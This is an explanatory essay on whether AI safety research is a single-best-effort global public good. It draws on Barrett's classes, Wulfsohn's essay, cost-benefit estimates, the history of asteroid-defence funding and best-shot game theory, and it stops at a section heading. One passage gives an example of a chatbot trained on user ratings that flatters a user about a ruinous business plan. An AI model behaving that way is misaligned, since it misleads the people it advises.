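# Is technical AI safety research a single-best-effort public good, and will rival states pay for it?

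## Public goods, safety research and the question

Technical AI safety research is the search for ways to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their makers intend and to keep those systems under human control. If one country paid for this research and published the results, every other country could use them. People everywhere would face less danger from advanced AI, even if their governments had spent nothing. The country that paid would bear all of the cost and receive only part of the benefit, so each government has some reason to hope that another will go first, which raises the question of who will pay.

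Economists had already studied this puzzle for vaccines, the climate, peacekeeping and asteroid defence, which they call global public goods. AI researchers have recently adopted the term. In September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement, reported in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, that the global reach of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". We can infer little from the label alone, since countries supply some global public goods without much trouble and others hardly at all.

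### Why public goods run short

A good is public if nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less of it for everyone else. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the metric system as an example. Anyone can use it, and doing so doesn't limit anyone else's use. Economists call a toll road a club good instead, because its owner can turn drivers away. Ocean fish aren't a public good either, because anyone can try to catch them but a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to others. A public good is global when its benefits reach every country.

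A published safety method is much like the metric system, but the resources needed to produce one are different. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out that computing power, research money and specialised talent are scarce and that their owners can withhold them. A company can also keep a finding to itself for a while. Blomquist and colleagues still think much of the knowledge counts as a public good, because it tends to spread in a field where researchers have usually posted their papers and code openly. Their argument depends on researchers continuing to share their work this way, which could change.

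Chin gives three reasons why markets supply too little of such goods. First, people can free ride, meaning they can enjoy the good while leaving others to pay for it, so sellers cannot charge them. Second, the benefit to any one person is often small even when the total is large. Third, the costs tend to come years before the benefits. All three reasons plausibly apply to research on the safety of advanced AI. A company that does the research pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

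Companies do have a reason to pay for some safety research. Few firms will hand their accounts to an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) if it makes unpredictable mistakes with money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes worries about reliability and security as a leading bottleneck to the adoption of agents. So the funding shortfall should be worst where customers have the least reason to pay, above all for protection against harms to strangers or to everyone.

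Inside a country, the state can make up a shortfall of this kind, for example by taxing people to pay for national defence or ordering factories to pollute less. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no world government can supply a global public good directly or enforce an agreement to supply it. Countries must therefore contribute voluntarily, and any arrangement between them has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that each country must find it worth keeping without being compelled.

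*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) estimates the resulting shortfall for the climate. Let γ be the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and let θ be one country's share of the world economy. If harm falls on countries in proportion to the size of their economies, a country that considers only its own interest sets its carbon price at θγ, the harm it suffers per ton. A world acting together would set the price at γ. The average price across all countries, weighted by size, is then γ multiplied by the sum of the squared shares, Σθ². With ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so both the carbon price and the cut in emissions are only a tenth of the efficient level. For the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus puts the figure at about 12 percent. The model is very simple (countries choose once and do not trade), but a more detailed one with 12 regions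 gave 11 percent for the price.

The calculation is different for a public good that one country can supply alone. A country with a quarter of the world economy would price carbon at a quarter of the right level, but it would pay for an entire asteroid defence if its quarter of the benefit exceeded the cost.

### Barrett's five classes

Barrett built a classification on differences of this sort in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, reproduced the scheme and applied it to AI. Its main lines are these:

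| Class | Supply depends on | Example | Must countries share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one country or a coalition | Asteroid defence | Yes, when they provide the good together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
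| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough countries take part |

Economists also call single best effort "best shot". Its attraction is that one country's effort can be enough. Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* gives satellite navigation as a less dramatic example than asteroids: a country can gain more from such a system than it spends on building it, even if foreigners use the signal too. Polio eradication is the opposite case, because one country that fails to vaccinate can keep the virus a threat to all the others, however much they spend.

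Whether countries will supply a public good depends on more than its class. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change are both aggregate-effort goods, yet the Montreal Protocol on ozone succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did not. Anomaly, following Barrett, credits Montreal's trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, and adds that substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals were cheap while substitutes for fossil fuels were not.

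Barrett lists knowledge as a single-best-effort good. Safety research produces knowledge about how to build and supervise machines, so it is natural to guess at first that it belongs in this class too.

### What safety researchers are looking for

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, define the field as research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and they exclude research on AI policy. Their agenda covers how to measure a system's dangers, build it well, control it once it is in use, and prepare society for the failures that happen anyway. Two older problems recur in much of this work, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made their names familiar.

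The value-loading problem, which most researchers now call "alignment", is how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give sound advice and trains it to earn high ratings from users. People often rate agreement highly, so the training may succeed in raising ratings but produce a chatbot that tells a user his ruinous business plan is excellent. Bengio and colleagues count this among the problems that need research now, because chatbots have reinforced harmful beliefs in vulnerable people.

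The control problem is how to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it has unintended goals. A firm might let an AI agent pay its invoices while separate software holds any payments that look wrong until a person has checked them. This helps even if the firm is unsure of the agent's goals, so control is useful while alignment remains unsolved.

These are small examples, but Wulfsohn had in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses human abilities, where a failure of alignment or control could destroy humanity's future. A fix for a flattering chatbot may not work on such a system, and that possibility is much of the case for paying for research early.

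### Finding a method, applying it, and slowing down

Funding safety research would not by itself make AI safe, because safety also depends on decisions by different people who face different costs.

Finding a safety method is research that one good laboratory may be able to do alone, but every developer has to apply the method to each dangerous system it builds. The developer may have to give up time, money or performance to do so, a loss called a "safety tax". Slowing down means that developers hold back for a while to give researchers time to find a method and engineers time to apply it.

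Some known safety methods are already going unused. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. For tools that detect AI-made sexual abuse imagery, for example, they judge that the main barrier is standardisation and adoption. More research funding would do little to remove that barrier.

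Barrett's classes separate the tasks fairly well. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), as single-best-effort goods. They treat basic safety capacity and monitoring as a weakest-link good, since unsafe development in any one country could endanger the rest, and developing common assessment standards as an aggregate-effort good. Slowing down looks most like mutual restraint, because a pause by one developer gains little time if its rivals carry on. A country might therefore have good reason to pay for the research but still be unable to get the results used, or to get enough time to use them.

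### Races, companies and governments

In an AI race, states or companies gain from reaching advanced AI before their rivals. According to a paper summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a race could bring useful AI sooner. But competitors may rush to be first, and cutting safety work is an obvious way to save time.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes racing from free riding. A free rider spends little on safety because it expects to benefit from what others spend, while a racer spends little because it fears losing, and might do so even if it were certain that nobody else would do the research. A joint fund could address free riding over research costs, but it would not by itself make a racer willing to give up its lead.

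Who is racing also matters. Wulfsohn wrote about a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence, through large state projects or tight regulation, which he said differed from the industry-led development of his day. Ten years later, companies still do most of the frontier work. Bengio and colleagues report that revenues from the most advanced models have grown by more than 400 percent in a year. They expect this year's investment in AI to exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, and find that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts.

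A government that wants to pay for safety research today usually has to work with or bypass the firms that own the most advanced systems and employ many of the people who understand them. These firms could make the best single effort themselves. They also compete with one another within the same country, so a truce between states would not end the competition between them.

Views differ on what states will do. Wulfsohn argued in 2016 that technical safety research is enough like asteroid defence that some government would make a substantial attempt at it, so long as there is no race. A less hopeful view, which draws on the economist Jack Hirshleifer's analysis of best-shot goods, is that several states able to pay may each wait for another to do it. Theorists of the AI race argue that competition directly reduces safety effort, because care takes time and the prize goes to whoever finishes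 first. Others reply that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, which gives rivals who understand this a selfish reason to be careful.

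## The view that one motivated state would pay

The most hopeful answer comes from an essay by Michael Wulfsohn that AI Impacts published on 8 August 2016. (An older copy carries Katja Grace's name, but the current one credits Wulfsohn.) Most of the essay is pessimistic about governments, and the hopeful part is a single paragraph with several conditions.

Wulfsohn starts from "friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence that is safe and that its owners use to benefit humanity. He treats this as a bundle of public goods, which can fall into different classes of Barrett's scheme. He assumes that national governments lead development because the scheme concerns their incentives.

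Part of the bundle is fair use of a superintelligence. The leaders who controlled it could keep its benefits for their own country or political allies, either by giving it values that favour them or by directing it themselves. Everyone else depends on those leaders holding back, so Wulfsohn classes fair use as mutual restraint. He expects it to be hard to achieve, since other governments would probably see any country developing superintelligence as a serious threat, and their fear of falling behind could start a race. He adds that superintelligence may be decades away, and that by then there may be more great powers, with different values and little trust in one another.

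The technical problems of value loading and control are another part of the bundle. Wulfsohn writes that "in isolation" they are a single-best-effort good like asteroid defence, which some countries often have an interest in supplying by themselves. He concludes that "a substantial attempt" at solving them would be likely if governments led AI development and were not racing.

This claim is weaker than it may appear, because a substantial attempt can fail or come too late. Wulfsohn has also just explained why a race could easily start, so he is predicting what states would do under conditions that he doubts will hold. He then says that more early work on the technical problems would probably be very beneficial "in reality", which suggests that he did not expect governments to do this work.

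### When a state gains by paying alone

A state that considers only its own interest will pay for a whole programme if its expected benefit, b, exceeds the programme's cost, c. For research that makes a catastrophe less likely, b is the fall in the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by what the state would lose in it.

Suppose states A, B and C would gain 60, 30 and 10 billion dollars from a programme that costs 40 billion. A pays for all of it and comes out 20 billion ahead, while B and C benefit without paying. A might resent this, but it is still better off than without the programme, and the states don't have to negotiate a treaty.

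The result depends on the cost. If the programme cost 70 billion, no state would pay for it alone, even though the three together would gain 100 billion. To fund it, they would have to share the cost. If it cost only 25 billion, both A and B would gain by paying alone, and each would have some reason to wait and see whether the other paid first.

A may also stop too early. Suppose expanding its programme would cost another 15 billion and bring benefits worth 12 billion to A, 6 billion to B and 2 billion to C. The total benefit of 20 billion would exceed the cost, but A would refuse because its own share is only 12 billion. This matters more for research than for deflecting an asteroid, because a deflection either works or doesn't, while there is nearly always more research to do.

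In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to supply it alone. A, B and C are a privileged group when the cost is 40 billion. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, which may have the resources and the motive to contribute to AI safety whatever other countries do. Their example is a great power that sets and enforces safety standards mainly for its own benefit, keeps its technological lead, and makes other countries safer as a side effect.

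They also warn that great powers acting alone may encourage racing, which would undo some of the benefit. In the example, B might see A's safety programme as part of a bid for superintelligence and speed up its own work. The gains of 60, 30 and 10 billion would then all be overestimates.

### What the research could be worth to one country

Whether any real state is in A's position depends on the size of b. Two recent calculations suggest that the United States is in that position, probably by a wide margin, even if its government cares only about Americans.

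*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from advanced AI with the risk from Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its yearly output (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000.

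This is what it would be worth to remove the risk entirely, but money may remove only some of it. Jones therefore derives a rule for the best share of income to spend, s:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, or $10 million divided by $56,000, which is about 180. Jones takes 1 percent for δ and a cautious 0.01 for η. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

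Jones's full model produces much larger numbers. In its baseline case, the world faces a one-off 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. Both results exclude any value placed on future generations.

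Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, a selfish country should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1 percent and the other inputs stay at their baseline values.

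The model's weakest input is the effect of spending, which Jones assumes because nobody has measured it. One percent of US GDP is around $280 billion a year, and safety research probably could not use that much soon because so few people can do it. The model is therefore better evidence that the problem is worth a lot of money than that any particular budget would be well spent.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley list measures the American government could fund now to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They estimate that these would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They then apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

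They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is at least five ninths of the world's population. They judge that the whole list would lower the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 lives on average in a US population of 330 million. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion, still comfortably more than the cost. With inputs that they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

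AI is a small part of this spending. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance together, and they do not estimate the benefit separately. On their figures, cutting the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand is worth $646 billion to Americans, so a $10 billion programme would break even if it cut that chance by about one in 65,000. Only someone very pessimistic about the research would doubt that it would achieve that.

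So Shulman and Thornley allow about $1 billion a year for AI, while Jones's average of 8.1 percent of GDP comes to more than $2 trillion a year. These figures are compatible because Jones calculates how much would be worth spending if the money reduced the risk at an assumed rate, while Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of work that a government could start with. The smaller sum matters more for Wulfsohn's argument because many countries could afford it. By the same arithmetic, a rich country of 50 million people would break even on the $10 billion if the research cut the risk by about one in 10,000. Several states may well be in A's position.

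For more expensive projects, there may be no single state willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not pay for it alone. A coalition that split the cost would gain from it.

These are estimates of what a government *should* pay. Jones thinks we are very likely investing too little, and Shulman and Thornley think the United States seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, this counts somewhat against Wulfsohn's prediction, since a government can be in A's position for years and still not pay, perhaps because the danger seems remote or no powerful group is asking for the money.

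### Who has paid for asteroid defence

Asteroid defence should be an easy case for the theory. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that rich countries have the most to lose economically from an impact and can best afford to prevent one. It names the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union as the most active funders. No treaty required them to pay, so the theory is right that some rich states will do so voluntarily, though the American record shows that they may be slow to act.

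In 1998, the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It took NASA twelve, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. In 2005, Congress set a harder target of finding 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, reports that for the next five years NASA spent under $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. By January 2019, astronomers had found only about 40 percent of these asteroids.

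Funding did eventually grow. The figures below come from Dreier and, for 2024, from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Fiscal year | NASA's planetary defence budget | Main use or reason for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Time on ground telescopes |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Wider search, linked to plans for sending astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Search for an asteroid that NASA could move into lunar orbit |
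| 2019 | $157 million | DART, a test of deflection ($98 million) |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope ($255.7 million) |

Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, notes that the arguments for the search were no better in 2010 than in 2005. The politics had changed, because the White House wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and NASA therefore needed to find suitable ones. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory that manages it had no other planetary mission coming up.

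*Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* gives more credit to the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. But as Dreier points out, the White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase by then, so the explosion cannot explain that increase, though it may have helped with later ones. The expected benefit of finding asteroids already existed before the funding increased, and it was not enough by itself to get the money.

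One country paid for the first test of an asteroid deflection method that could protect everyone, and others then paid to learn more from it. The test, DART, cost about $314 million, the sum of the yearly amounts in Dreier's table, some of which were still projections. In 2022 the DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its path. The European Space Agency's *Watch live* reports that the agency's Hera spacecraft arrived in November 2026 to study the results.

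The search for asteroids is still far behind. NEO Surveyor, the telescope that NASA is building to finish it, needed $170 million for 2023, but NASA asked for $40 million and Congress gave it $90 million, according to Popular Science. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, says that funding constraints led NASA to move the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raise the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. After launch, the telescope will need 10 to 12 years to meet the 2005 target, which means 2038 at the earliest, 18 years after the 2020 deadline. In October, NASA was still preparing the telescope's sunshade (NASA, 2026).

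Current budgets are much healthier. For 2026, Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million, about 1.2 percent of NASA's $24.4 billion budget and more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a House bill would give the telescope $283.7 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, when Smith (2026) described the Senate's proposal in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. In its 2025 plan, NASA expected planetary defence spending to fall to $81 million in 2028 as the cost of building the telescope declined.

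As the theory predicts, a state did make a substantial attempt. But it took more than a decade to start, and much of the money came because asteroid defence happened to suit other plans.

### Where the comparison with asteroids fails

A twenty-year delay in finding asteroids is probably tolerable, because large impacts are rare. But safety research has to produce a method before anyone builds a system that needs it. Jones's baseline case allows ten years, whereas the search for 140-metre asteroids will have taken more than thirty.

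With AI, the deadline also depends on what states and companies do. No state gains from an asteroid arriving sooner, and the United States does not fall behind China by watching for one. But the countries best able to pay for AI safety research are also likely to gain most from reaching advanced AI first, and the money, computers and researchers they put into safety can't be used to get there sooner. This is why Wulfsohn limits his prediction to a world without a race.

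Deflecting an asteroid also protects every state, whichever one pays, but a superintelligence that reliably does what its makers intend may serve only its makers. If A solves the value-loading problem and then gives its system values that favour A, B may lose far more than the 30 billion it expected to gain. A would have a stronger motive to pay for the research, and B would have good reason to fear it. Wulfsohn can class the technical problems with asteroid defence only because he has put fair use in a separate category.

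He proposes to secure fair use through a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons. He thinks such a taboo could form if every country trying to build superintelligence understood how much was at stake, perhaps with the help of a treaty that required safety measures and a fair division of the benefits. He trusts self-interest to produce a serious research effort, but he thinks countries would need some kind of agreement to create the conditions for it.

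## The view that states would wait for one another

Wulfsohn asks whether one state would gain by paying for the research alone. If two states would, each may wait for the other to pay, which is why many economists think best-shot goods are especially prone to free riding. The idea goes back to Hirshleifer, who in 1983 compared three ways separate contributions can combine into a public good.

### Hirshleifer's three formulas

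Suppose states A, B and C contribute 10, 6 and 2 units of effort. The class of public good determines how much of the good everyone receives and how much everyone loses if B stops contributing.

| Class | Amount supplied | With contributions of 10, 6 and 2 | If B contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 18 | 12 |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 0 |
| Single best effort | max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 10 | 10 |

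In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares a best-shot good to a city defended by several walls, of which only the highest matters. Anyone working on the second-highest wall therefore has no reason to continue.

B is in that position, so by stopping it saves its six units of effort and loses nothing. If the good were weakest-link, B would lose the entire benefit by contributing nothing, so it would have a selfish reason to keep going. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) therefore predicts the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods.

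Free riding on a best-shot good isn't always wasteful, though. If A's laboratory has found a safety method that works, B gains nothing by paying another laboratory to find it again. Hirshleifer showed, in Varian's summary, that it is generally efficient for only the cheapest provider to contribute to such a good. Free riding becomes a problem if A also contributes nothing, or if whoever pays buys too little.

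Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, also use a research breakthrough as their example of a best-shot good, but they think pure cases are uncommon between countries. Salk and Sabin each produced a polio vaccine, and the second-best effort still did some good. They call such goods "better-shot", because the largest contribution matters most but smaller ones add something. Safety research is probably closer to this, since a second team may notice what the first one missed. That makes the problem milder, but in their worked example every equilibrium (a set of choices where no country gains by changing only its own) still has one country contributing two units and the other one or none.

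### The waiting game

Suppose a research programme costs 40 billion dollars, and A would gain 60 billion from it and B 50 billion. Either state would pay if it were sure that the other would not. Their net gains, in billions, are:

| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 20, B 10 | A 20, B 50 |
| A waits | A 60, B 10 | A 0, B 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one state pays. If A pays, B does best to wait, and A does best to keep paying because it would otherwise lose its 20 billion. The same holds if B pays and A waits. The research gets done either way, but each state prefers that the other pay. Arce and Sandler call this difficulty the "curse of symmetry", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. When countries are alike, nothing about them determines which one should bear the cost.

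The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each state pays with some probability and neither knows what the other will do. The probabilities have to leave both states indifferent between paying and waiting, since otherwise a state would choose the better option. B gets 10 billion for certain by paying. If it waits, it gets 50 billion when A pays and nothing when A doesn't, so B is indifferent when A pays with probability 10/50, or 0.2. A gets 20 billion by paying, or 60 billion by waiting if B pays, so A is indifferent when B pays with probability 20/60, or 1/3.

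The chance that nobody pays is then 0.8 × 2/3, or about 53 percent, even though both governments want the programme. There is also a 7 percent chance that both pay and one of them wastes its 40 billion. On average A comes out 20 billion ahead and B 10 billion, exactly what each could have had by paying for the programme itself, so neither gains anything by holding out for a free ride.

A has more to gain than B but pays less often, because A's probability of paying has to leave B indifferent between paying and waiting. That probability therefore depends on B's gain, not A's. B nets only 10 billion by paying, so even a small chance that A will pay is enough to tempt B to wait. If A's gain doubled to 120 billion, A would still pay 20 percent of the time. B's probability would rise to two thirds, because A would need a much better chance of a free ride to be willing to wait.

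The 53 percent figure is better read as an illustration of how badly things can go between two governments that can't predict each other than as a forecast, because the mixed equilibrium is fragile. If A thinks B is even slightly more likely than one in three to pay, A should wait for certain, and once B realises this, B should pay. Small changes in belief therefore push the states towards one of the equilibria in which somebody pays.

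### A lone provider stops too early

In the waiting game, a state either buys a single research programme or doesn't. In practice it also chooses how much research to buy. Suppose that k billion dollars of research is worth v√k billion dollars to a state, so that each extra billion spent adds less value than the one before. Let v be 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

If A pays alone, it chooses k to maximise 6√k − k. The best choice is 9, where one more dollar of research brings A one more dollar of benefit. But the three states together value the research at 10√k, and 10√k − k is greatest when k is 25. A therefore buys just over a third of what would be best for the group. A would be worse off buying more on its own, because its net gain would fall from 9 billion to 5 billion if it paid for all 25 billion.

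The result can be worse if B cares nearly as much as A. With a v of 4 instead of 3, B would buy 4 billion of research if it had to pay alone. That research is worth 12 billion to A, but A would net only 9 billion by paying for its own larger programme, so it prefers to let B pay. The world then gets 4 billion of research instead of the 9 billion A would have bought without B.

If safety research were an aggregate-effort good, A would only need to add 5 billion to B's 4 billion to get the benefit of 9 billion. With a pure best-shot good, separate efforts don't add up, so A would have to spend the whole 9 billion itself. Published research doesn't fit the pure case exactly, because A's scientists can build on what B's scientists have found.

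### Who ends up paying

In Varian's model, each party's payoff is the value v it places on success, multiplied by the probability of success, minus a cost c for each unit of its effort. Varian concludes that the party with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work, even if another party could do it for less. Suppose success is worth 60 to A, which pays 3 for each unit of effort, and 20 to B, which pays 2. A's ratio is 20 and B's is 10, so A does the work, although B could do it for two thirds of the cost. This mismatch may be small for AI, because the countries with the most at stake also tend to have the best laboratories.

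Varian treats this conclusion as obvious for best-shot goods, but Cornes and Hartley (2007) qualify it in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. They agree that only one party contributes, but show that it need not be the richest one or the one who wants the good most. In their example, two people have the same tastes but different incomes. Either can be the sole provider if the richer person's income is at most twice the other's. Above that ratio, only the richer person can. They also find that if one person gives income to the other, this can determine who contributes and leave both better off.

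The order of moves also matters. Suppose A and B have v of 6 and 4, and A moves first by irrevocably announcing that it will buy nothing. B then buys 4 billion of research and A free rides. If B makes the announcement first, A buys 9 billion. Varian concludes that, in general, moving first is an advantage because the first mover can pick the outcome it prefers, and that moving in turn never produces more of the good than moving at once and may produce less. When parties move in turn, the most is supplied if the party that values the good less goes first.

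### How people play these games

Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the three formulas with paid volunteers. Duffy and Feltovich, in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, describe the best-shot version. One player chooses how much to invest, and the other sees that choice before making their own. Both benefit from the larger investment, but each pays for their own. Harrison and Hirshleifer did not tell the players that they all had the same payoffs, but when Prasnikar and Roth repeated the game in 1992, they told some of the players.

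*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) gives the payoffs from the repeat. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player, the second $0.95, the third $0.90 and so on, and every unit cost its buyer $0.82. Someone paying alone should stop at four units, since the fifth is worth only $0.80. The theory predicts that the first player will buy nothing and earn $3.70, leaving the second to buy four units and earn $0.42. The two players' combined earnings would have been highest at 12 units.

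Harrison and Hirshleifer report that when players chose in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three formulas. When players chose at the same time, which is closer to the waiting game, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. In the 1992 repeat, each person played ten rounds against different opponents. By the tenth, the predicted split of zero and four was the most common result, whether or not players knew each other's payoffs. Among those who did know, every first player had learned to buy nothing.

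This is striking because people are usually more generous than theories that assume selfishness predict. *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) tested 126 students in a best-shot game and two aggregate-effort games, for which the theory predicted nearly identical outcomes. In each pair, one player would buy nine units if alone and the other would buy eight. In the best-shot game, the player who would buy nine moved first. According to the theory, that player should have bought nothing and earned $1.14, leaving the other to buy eight units and earn $0.35.

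Over the last five of 14 rounds, 61 percent of the best-shot games ended exactly this way. In the aggregate-effort games, the predicted outcome occurred in only 17 percent of cases when players moved in turn and 1 percent when they moved at the same time. Many players in those games contributed similar amounts instead. Andreoni and colleagues think that people resist an unequal result when they can see a fairer one that would also leave the worse-off player with more money. Players can split the cost in an aggregate-effort game, but in a best-shot game matching the other player's contribution wastes money, so the second player has little to gain by resisting the unequal result.

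Generosity is therefore a weak answer to Hirshleifer for this class of good. Unlike students playing for about $13, governments meet the same rivals repeatedly, which could make them more stubborn. Duffy and Feltovich point out that a second player can build a reputation for toughness by answering a low investment with a low investment. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) reports similar behaviour in an aggregate-effort game. Late contributors sometimes punished early ones who had given little by giving less than would have served their own interest. The early contributors gave more as a result and lost their predicted advantage, though total contributions were still lower than when everyone moved at once. A state that withheld safety research to punish its rival would also harm itself and everyone else.

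### When waiting would matter

Even if few states could run a serious programme, as supporters of the hopeful view can argue, there could still be a large risk that none of them would pay for one. If two identical states each gain 50 billion from a programme that costs 40 billion, the chance that nobody pays in the mixed equilibrium is 64 percent. With three states it is 72 percent, and with very many it approaches 80 percent. A single state would pay, because its gain exceeds the cost, so most of the increase in risk comes from adding the second state. Large companies may add to the risk, since a government can wait for them to pay as well.

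Unequal stakes help more. In the game above, if B's gain fell below 40 billion, B would never pay and A would have nobody to wait for. Smaller differences may also help, by making it clearer to everyone who ought to act. In *Heterogeneity, Coordination and the Provision of Best-Shot Public Goods*, Cherry, Cotten and Kroll (2013) found in the laboratory that differences between players made the outcome more efficient, although not always because the players coordinated better. It is hard to say whether the stakes in AI safety are unequal enough to help, since the United States and China both have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe and neither is obviously the one that should pay.

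States can also see much of what their rivals do. If A visibly refuses to pay in the 60 and 50 billion game, B's best response is to pay, and the research goes ahead. Arce and Sandler argue that an alliance or treaty can help countries simply by giving each one a signal about what to do. A public coin toss would be enough. If a fair coin decided who paid, A would average 40 billion and B 30 billion, instead of 20 and 10. Neither would need to be forced to comply, because whichever state the coin picked would still prefer paying to having no programme. Rivals on speaking terms could probably agree on something that simple.

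Without such an agreement, states that can watch each other may simply wait, because a government that refuses to pay today can change its mind next year. Suppose each year of waiting costs a state 5 percent of what it would net by paying. A then loses 1 billion a year by waiting but saves 40 billion if B gives in first, so waiting is worthwhile for A if B has at least a 2.5 percent chance of giving in that year. B loses only half a billion a year, so waiting is worthwhile for B if A has at least a 1.25 percent chance of giving in. If both states give in at exactly these rates, the programme starts after about 27 years on average, which could be as bad as never starting if the research has a deadline.

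These numbers all depend on the assumption that the programme costs nearly as much as it is worth to each state. In the mixed equilibrium with two states, the chance that nobody pays is the cost divided by A's gain, multiplied by the cost divided by B's gain. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a $10 billion programme that cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 10,000 would be worth about $65 billion to the United States. If it were worth half as much to a rival, the chance that nobody paid would be about 5 percent, and the average delay in the contest of patience would fall to about three years. Waiting for others is therefore a poor explanation for a government's failure to fund a cheap and valuable programme, unless its officials think the programme is worth far less than these estimates.

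The hopeful view's prediction that some state will start is better supported than its prediction of how much that state will do. When states have unequal stakes and can see each other's moves, that can settle which of them pays, but it gives the payer no reason to count the benefits to other countries. The students in Andreoni and colleagues' best-shot game mostly worked out who should pay, but in the last five rounds they still supplied an average of only 7.33 units, when 17 would have earned each pair the most money.

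## The view that a race cuts safety effort
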